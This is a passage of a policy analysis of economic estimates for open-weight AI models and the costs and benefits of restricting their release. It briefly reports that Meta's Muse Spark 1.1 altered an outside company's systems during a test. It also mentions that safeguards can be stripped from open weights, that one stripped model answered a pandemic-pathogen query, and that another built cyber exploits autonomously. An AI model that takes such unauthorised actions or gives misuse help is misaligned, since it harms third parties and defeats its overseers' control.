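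Gartner's wording changes the claim in three ways. It replaces "would" with "will". It uses the word "arbitrage", which means profiting from two prices for the same thing and so implies that open and closed models are interchangeable, the most doubtful step in the original. It also assigns to two kinds of company a saving that Nagle and Yue calculated for every buyer. To save that much at Nagle and Yue's rate of 70.6%, those companies would together need to spend about $35 billion a year on closed models, far more than the $14.2 billion that Gartner had forecast for the whole world in 2025.

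Gartner's title also makes clear that the software company is supposed to keep the money. Suppose a company spends $20 on closed models for each $100 subscription it sells. Switching to open models cuts that to $6 and adds $14 to its margin, while its customers still pay $100. The same money can be called "consumer savings" in one document and "product margins" in another because the software company is the consumer of tokens.

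Adoption figures change in the same way. Ramaswamy and Perault state that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, without saying who counted them or how. The American Action Forum then repeats the figure as something "a report shows". Lambert and Brand's count of new adapted models is better evidence for a similar claim.

### Who paid, and what that tells a reader

Three of the organisations behind these figures, Meta, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), signed the July 2026 letter against early restrictions on open weights, according to AI News (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opens with the history of open-source software, the same analogy that the 3.5 figure relies on.

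Most of the research is connected to Frank Nagle. He was the Linux Foundation's advising chief economist in June 2025, when he wrote about the Meta-commissioned report. By December he was lecturing at Harvard as well as working at MIT, according to GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025). His biography lists awards and grants from the Linux Foundation, GitHub and the Sloan Foundation, the last of which has no obvious stake. Nagle and Yue's paper lists the Linux Foundation among his affiliations on its first page, but most people who quote the $24.8 billion figure don't mention that affiliation.

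A sponsor can mislead readers without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose five honest teams, each using a sound method, estimate the same quantity at $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $20 billion. If a company advertises only the last estimate, the public hears a figure nearly seven times the median. Sponsors also choose which questions researchers study. Meta commissioned a report on the benefits of open-source AI, so readers should not expect it to cover the costs in detail.

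A funder's interest in a result doesn't make the number wrong. Nagle and Yue published an estimate of realised value, at most $1.23 billion, that undercuts their own headline figure of $24.8 billion. The least reliable input to the headline figure, the size of the market, came from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Anyone who rejected the figure because the Linux Foundation was involved, or accepted it because Menlo has the opposite interest, would have missed this weakness. Funding is a good reason to look up the method, the baseline and the results that the press release left out.

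### Economic claims for restriction

Figures from supporters of restriction deserve the same scrutiny, but there are few to check. The clearest is in the foreword to a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, which the House select committee on China published jointly with the chamber's homeland security committee (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The chairmen write that removing such technology "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars".

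This statement about telephone equipment became a forecast about AI when others repeated it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports it as a warning that removing Chinese models will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Meta similarly applied a claim about software to models.

The committees' evidence suggests that models are easier to replace than equipment. DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If that took five engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, the replacement would cost $625,000, and 1,600 such replacements would cost $1 billion. That total is conceivable across the whole economy, but DoorDash and similar companies would pay it unless Congress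 compensated them, as it did the carriers.

The cost of removing Chinese models also counts against a ban imposed today. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both companies would have to start replacing these models at once. The cost supports early action only for companies that have not yet adopted the models, and only if the government would otherwise force them to remove the models later.

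The committees also concede that price, customisation and near-frontier performance are driving adoption, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on the same terms. This is useful evidence that users benefit, because the committees want less use of Chinese models. IANS adds that Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending data can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models.

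None of the works discussed here puts a dollar figure on the harm that restricting open weights would prevent. Dean Ball's argument about investment includes no total. The best-known warnings concern catastrophes. Ramaswamy and Perault cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on biological attacks, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Converting such a warning into dollars would require estimates of the added probability of an attack and the damage it would do. The harm could still be large, and when only one side of a debate has dollar figures, that side's case can look better supported than it is.

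### The figures graded

The grades below show how well each figure supports the claim people usually make with it, which often differs from the claim in the original study.

| Figure | What it measures | Baseline | Actual or potential | Funder or interest | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.8 trillion and "3.5 times more" | Cost of every firm rebuilding its open-source software | No open source, and nothing to buy instead | Hypothetical loss | Linux Foundation sponsored the study | Weak: an upper limit, and about software |
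| 89% of AI-using organisations | Use of some open technology, probably not only models | None | Actual | Meta commissioned the report; Linux Foundation ran the survey | Weak for use of open models |
| Two thirds find it cheaper | Opinion about the cost of deployment | Proprietary models, with no set workload | Perceived | Meta commissioned the report | Weak as evidence of cost |
| $170–290 billion in manufacturing, $150–260 billion in health care | Gains from all AI | Industry without the added AI | Potential | McKinsey estimates, which Meta quotes | None for open models |
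| $24.8 billion (Nagle and Yue) | Lower bills if users left closed models that open ones beat on price and a benchmark | Closed models at summer 2025 list prices | Potential | Nagle works for the Linux Foundation | Weak: rough size only, and probably too high |
| $25 billion "arbitrage" (Gartner) | Extra margin for software sellers | Closed models at current prices | Potential | Gartner sells research to those sellers | Very weak: no method in the abstract |
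| $350 million to $1.23 billion (Nagle and Yue) | Extra cost to current users if open models vanished | Cheapest closed model that scores at least as high | Actual, for 2025 | Nagle works for the Linux Foundation | Fair for hosted use in 2025; omits local use and fine-tuning, and is now out of date |
| "Billions" to remove Chinese models (House committees) | Cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment | Never having adopted it | Actual for equipment, potential for models | Committee chairs who want less use of Chinese models | Weak: an analogy, with no estimate for AI |

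## Putting the estimates into a cost-benefit analysis of release restrictions

Officials weighing a limit on open-weight releases need to know what it would change, but most published figures measure something else. The most useful is Nagle and Yue's estimate of realised value, $350 million to $1.23 billion for 2025, because it covers benefits users already have. Estimating a rule's cost from that figure would still take several adjustments, which depend on the rule.

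### Five kinds of restriction

| Rule | What users lose | US status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing weights above a capability threshold | The difference between a blocked model and the best one still allowed, for as long as the ban lasts | Not law, though three bills would let the government block dangerous models |
| Delay before release | The same difference, for a few months per model | Not law |
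| Testing before release | The wait, plus the value of any model that fails | Voluntary, and open-weight models are reportedly exempt |
| Ban on government use of Chinese models | The cost to agencies and contractors of replacing them | Proposed in Congress |
| Export controls (a licence to send technology abroad) | In principle foreign users' access, in practice everyone's | Applied to closed models, not to published weights |

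Export controls are poorly suited to open weights because a developer that posts a file on a public website cannot reliably keep it from foreign users. A licence requirement for exports therefore works as a ban on publication. An article in Just Security argues that such controls would do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access.

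A testing requirement can also amount to a ban. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so no open-weight model could pass a test that required irremovable safeguards. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of something similar, saying it opposes a ban on open weights while seeking to prohibit whatever makes them good. The cost of a testing rule therefore depends mostly on what a model must do to pass.

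### American rules up to December 2026

No American law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded models whose weights are public. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system instead. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber ability to qualify. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

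Ten days later, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A developer that had released open weights could not have withdrawn access in this way, because others would already have copies.

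In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) reported that the voluntary reviews would exclude open models. Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, while MacCarthy (2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*) understood it to cover Chinese ones too. The White House had not published the framework by October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) lists its coverage as one of the things outsiders cannot establish.

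Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.
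- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Other proposals concern government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense, covering models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and models that others substantially derive from them. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

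The derivatives clause could cover many models, since Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new adapted models in February 2026 started from a Chinese one. A contractor may not know which model its supplier's model was adapted from. Zhou expects that some firms serving the government will rely less on Chinese models across their whole business. If so, the cost of what looks like a purchasing rule would also include commercial users' losses.

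### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairs, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. The inquiry also examined whether American organisations have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

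Smalley counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under the measures Smalley describes, Airbnb could keep using Alibaba's Qwen to answer its guests.

The committees make two different arguments, and the recommendations address them unequally. One is about dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the $5 billion programme Congress funded to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and new licences that require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate terms. A purchasing ban and an American alternative would reduce that dependence.

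The other argument is that Chinese developers are giving powerful hacking tools to everyone. A purchasing ban does not address this, because criminals are not government suppliers. Data theft is not a strong reason for the ban either. As IANS reports, Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American servers, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The remaining security benefit would come mainly from avoiding hidden flaws or biases in the weights, which ordinary tests may miss.

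### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

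The Act does not require approval before release, so its direct cost to users is smaller than that of a ban or a delay. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### The rules for counting

American agencies that write major regulations estimate costs and benefits under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in the White House. The office issued a new version in 2023, but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 original, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An analysis written now should therefore follow the 2003 text, under which agencies:

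- compare the rule with a baseline, their best estimate of the world without it
- report transfers separately from costs and benefits
- count effects on American citizens and residents, and report effects on other countries separately
- carry out a break-even analysis when they cannot put a value on an important benefit

Break-even analysis calculates how large an uncertain benefit must be to cover a rule's known costs. It suits release restrictions because analysts can roughly estimate the cost but have no reliable estimate of the harm. Someone still has to judge whether the rule is likely to reduce the harm by the required amount.

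The January 2025 deregulation order (Federal Register, 2025) also requires agencies to give their best approximation of each new regulation's total cost or savings. But it exempts national security rules, and Congress does not have to follow the circular when it passes a law. A release restriction could therefore take effect without any such analysis.

### From realised value to the cost of a rule

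The calculation has six steps.

1. Describe the world without the rule, including the models that foreign developers would release anyway and the falling price of closed models.
2. Describe the world with the rule. People keep the weights they have already downloaded, so a ban on new releases leaves them with older open models as well as closed ones.
3. Count each user's loss relative to the next-best option, which for many users will be one of those older open models.
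4. Separate transfers from losses. At the proportions in the first section's example, a $100 million loss to users would be a loss of about $19 million to society. Complaints about dumping also belong mostly in this step, because they concern who bears the cost of cheap models.
5. Decide whose welfare counts, and use the same boundary for costs and harms. An American count of the harm from a pandemic would leave out most of the victims.
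6. Add effects on investment. Nobody has measured whether free weights discourage spending on training, as Dean Ball argues, so the range should extend on both sides of zero.

### A six-month delay

Suppose a government delays the release of the strongest new open-weight models by six months, and that these models account for 30% of realised value. The 30% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the share.

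- Low: $0.35 billion × 30% × half a year = $0.05 billion
- High: $1.23 billion × 30% × half a year = $0.18 billion

Suppose the rule is meant to prevent an attack that would cause $100 billion of harm. That is equivalent to some 7,700 deaths at about $13 million for each death prevented, which is close to the value that American agencies use. The rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of the attack by 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points, which is the cost of the delay divided by the harm. A delay that cut the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.8% would be worth its cost even at the top of that range.

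| Value put into the calculation | Cost of the delay | Break-even cut, $1 billion harm | Break-even cut, $100 billion harm | Break-even cut, $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised value, low | $0.05bn | 5 points | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |
| Realised value, high | $0.18bn | 18 points | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| Ten times the low value | $0.5bn | 53 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
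| Ten times the high value | $1.8bn | impossible | 1.8 points | 0.18 points |
| $24.8 billion, wrongly used | $3.7bn | impossible | 3.7 points | 0.37 points |

The $1 billion column matches a threshold in a law Anthropic has proposed. The draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). For a $1 billion harm, even the cheapest delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the harm by at least 5 percentage points. Small disasters therefore have to be quite likely to justify a general delay, which favours rules aimed at particular models.

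### How far to trust the cost

The first two rows probably overstate the savings that users of hosted models would lose because of the delay. They count the whole difference between open and closed models as a loss, although most affected users could make do with an older open model.

The estimates leave out local use, fine-tuned models and the downward pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. Multiplying by ten is a crude way to account for these omissions and for growth since 2025.

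Multiplying the 2025 estimate by ten may not be enough. Open models' realised value on OpenRouter alone was perhaps $100 million to $365 million a year by September 2026. If OpenRouter then handled 3% of the market, the worldwide total would be $3.3 billion to $12.2 billion, about ten times the 2025 estimate, excluding local use. If it handled 1%, the total would be closer to thirty times the 2025 estimate. An analyst could narrow this range by finding out OpenRouter's current market share.

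The calculation covers a single six-month delay. Under a permanent six-month rule, some models would always be delayed, so both the cost and the benefit would recur. If the developers concerned stopped publishing weights altogether, users would lose $0.1 billion to $0.37 billion every year on the original estimate, instead of half that amount once.

### What the $24.8 billion would do

Applying the same steps to Nagle and Yue's larger figure of $24.8 billion gives a cost of $3.7 billion, 20 to 70 times the estimate based on realised value. To justify that cost, the delay would have to cut the probability of a $100 billion attack by 3.7 percentage points. Without the adjustments for affected models and duration, the cost would be the full $24.8 billion and the required cut about 25 percentage points.

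Both results are wrong because the $24.8 billion is an estimate of what users could save by switching to open models that are already available to them, but that they have not adopted. Delaying a release takes nothing from a company that would have stayed with its closed model anyway, and the open models behind the estimate have been public since 2025.

A small part of the $3.7 billion does belong in the analysis, because some companies would have switched to one of the delayed models during those six months. If they accounted for a twentieth of that figure and had no older open model to turn to, the delay would cost another $0.19 billion, doubling the high estimate. The number of users a delay would discourage from switching is therefore worth investigating, but the total that might eventually switch is not.

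### Testing and purchasing rules

By the same method, holding the affected models for a 30-day test, the longest access period under Executive Order 14409, would cost users $9 million to $31 million. If models worth a tenth of the affected value then failed and stayed blocked for a year, that would add $11 million to $37 million. The total, roughly $20 million to $70 million, is less than half the cost of the six-month delay, but it excludes the cost of the tests themselves and would rise quickly if many models failed.

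For a ban on government use, the main cost is replacing models that agencies and contractors have already built into their systems. At the $625,000 assumed earlier for a DoorDash-sized replacement, 200 replacements would have a one-time cost of $125 million. The count of 200 is invented, and the committees' first finding is that much of the use is hard to track. The continuing cost depends on the quality and price of the American alternatives. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, according to Zhou. If Beam does agencies' work nearly as well as Qwen for a similar price, the continuing cost will be small.

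### Marginal risk

The estimated benefit of a release restriction should count only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Suppose the chance of the $100 billion attack over six months is 1.0% with closed models, search engines and older weights, and 1.1% once a new open model is out. Delaying the model can lower that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would justify the delay under the low cost estimate but not under the high one.

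The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, used this standard in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it cannot settle whether to restrict those of 2026.

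The most important evidence since then concerns hacking. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American laboratory found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. The laboratory may have a commercial interest in that finding, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees add that a user can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

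This is good evidence of capability, and it bears on marginal risk because a laboratory can monitor the users of a closed model and cut off their access. It does not show how many extra attacks will succeed, which also depends on how fast defenders use similar models to repair their systems.

The committees' example of actual damage comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. For a cost-benefit analysis, it matters whether the attacker could have done the same with another model and how old the DeepSeek model was. If its weights had been public for a year before the attack, a six-month release delay would not have kept it from the attacker.

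Evidence about biological weapons is harder to interpret. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that the safeguards could be removed. But scientists published a laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, so an answer alone is weak evidence of added risk. To measure that risk, a study would have to compare how far people with the model get in the laboratory with how far similar people get using the internet and older models.

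### What a delay achieves

Delaying a release only postpones access, so the benefit depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose a model raises the chance of the $100 billion attack by 0.2 percentage points in its first year, after which defenders have repaired the weaknesses it can exploit. If defenders can use closed models to make those repairs before the open model is released, a six-month delay might remove half of the added risk, or 0.1 points. If they start only when attackers have the model, the delay moves the same risk to a later date and removes almost none of it.

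Delaying the release of open models is more likely to help defend against cyberattacks than against new pathogens. The UK AI Security Institute put open models' lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, so a six-month delay could roughly double the time defenders have. They can fix known flaws in that time, though hospitals and small firms are often slow to install the fixes. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and better surveillance, typically take longer than six months to put in place.

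### A release cannot be recalled

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies, so allowing a release is irreversible in a way that delaying it is not. Economists have studied this kind of asymmetry since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth postponing an irreversible decision to learn more first, even when the decision looks good on present evidence.

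Suppose a model would bring its users $40 million in its first six months and $160 million over the rest of its life, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million.

- Releasing it now is worth $200 million minus $100 million, or $100 million.
- Waiting six months for a perfect test, and releasing it only if it is safe, is worth about $160 million.

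The expected benefits of immediate release exceed its expected costs, but waiting is worth $60 million more. That advantage comes entirely from the information the test provides. If the test catches a dangerous model only 40% of the time, $60 million of expected harm remains and waiting is worth no more than releasing now. With a less reliable test, or no test, the delay loses money in this example.

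The 2003 circular treats the value of waiting mainly as a reason for agencies to postpone a costly rule until they know more. Because nobody can undo the release of open weights, the same reasoning can support a temporary restriction on release. Restrictions may also have lasting effects. A laboratory that disbands its open-model team during a two-year ban may not rebuild it, and customers who move to foreign suppliers may not return.

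### Releases from abroad

American release restrictions do not bind Chinese developers, so if an equally capable Chinese model appears two months into a six-month delay, the delay prevents only two months of misuse. If four fifths of the added risk remains despite the delay because attackers can use foreign weights, the American model would have to add a risk of 0.26 to 0.92 percentage points to justify the delay at the original costs, five times the earlier threshold.

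Ordinary users can also switch to the Chinese model, which lowers the cost of delaying American ones. If they switch as easily as attackers do, the cost and the benefit fall by about the same proportion, and the break-even point hardly moves. Adding a ban on Chinese models is much worse than the delay alone, because companies would obey both rules and attackers would ignore them.

MacCarthy argues that a US ban on dangerous foreign weights could be enforced, because attackers need somewhere to get the file and somewhere to run it, and a ban can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would make a banned model harder for most people to use, and it may stop careless criminals. But a well-funded group needs only one copy of the weights and some chips of its own. Catastrophic attacks are most likely to come from such groups, so the ban would be most effective against ordinary users,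 whose lost benefits make up its cost.

National rules could become more effective if China stops releasing its strongest models, or if its laboratories fall further behind because distillation becomes harder. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable, and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access. On distillation, Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If fewer strong foreign weights appear, an American delay prevents more harm, but users also lose more because they have fewer substitutes.

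Agreement between governments would address the problem directly. MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market as leverage in safety talks with China about narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons. A commentary in Lawfare likewise rejects the assumption that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. Neither argument shows that a unilateral rule would be effective, but both are reasons to estimate a rule's benefit with and without Chinese cooperation.

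### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept every benefit of open models described so far, because a short, narrow rule removes only a small part of those benefits. Older weights stay available, and in late 2025 nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models well below the best. On the 2025 figures, the six-month delay costs less than $0.2 billion. Even at ten times that cost, it would break even if it cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, whose losses would be permanent, by about 0.2 percentage points.

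Evidence since 2024 has also strengthened their case. According to the committees, an open model with similar cyber skills came out five months after a closed model that was too dangerous to release. If governments wait for proof of a catastrophe before restricting releases, the weights responsible will already be public.

MacCarthy also argues that exempting open-weight models from the review applied to closed ones would be inconsistent. The administration reviews closed models because it thinks they may be dangerous, and publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Exempting version 1.2 from a review designed for models like 1.1 is hard to defend on grounds of risk.

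### The case against

Opponents can accept that the harm may be enormous and still doubt that a national rule would reduce it. Determined attackers can use foreign or older weights, while hospitals, small firms and researchers would comply. A Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead the governments, universities and start-ups that need open models to build on Chinese ones. A Truth on the Market article favors a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Greater reliance on Chinese models and less access to defensive tools would both add to the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.

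Another objection is to break-even analysis itself. If the harm is $10 trillion, the delay breaks even by removing a risk of 1 in 54,000, even at the high cost estimate, and no test or expert can distinguish that from no reduction. If the disaster is large enough, almost any rule will pass. An agency should therefore explain how the rule would prevent the harm, and estimate how much of the risk would remain through foreign weights, before it divides the cost by the damage.

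Opponents of a delay also need better evidence. They usually cite the large savings estimates, which have little bearing on a delay. The losses that could outweigh its benefits are those of users with no substitute. Opponents would strengthen their case far more by counting the organisations that can use AI only on their own machines, and measuring the work they could not do with last year's open models, than by producing another estimate of what everyone else might save.
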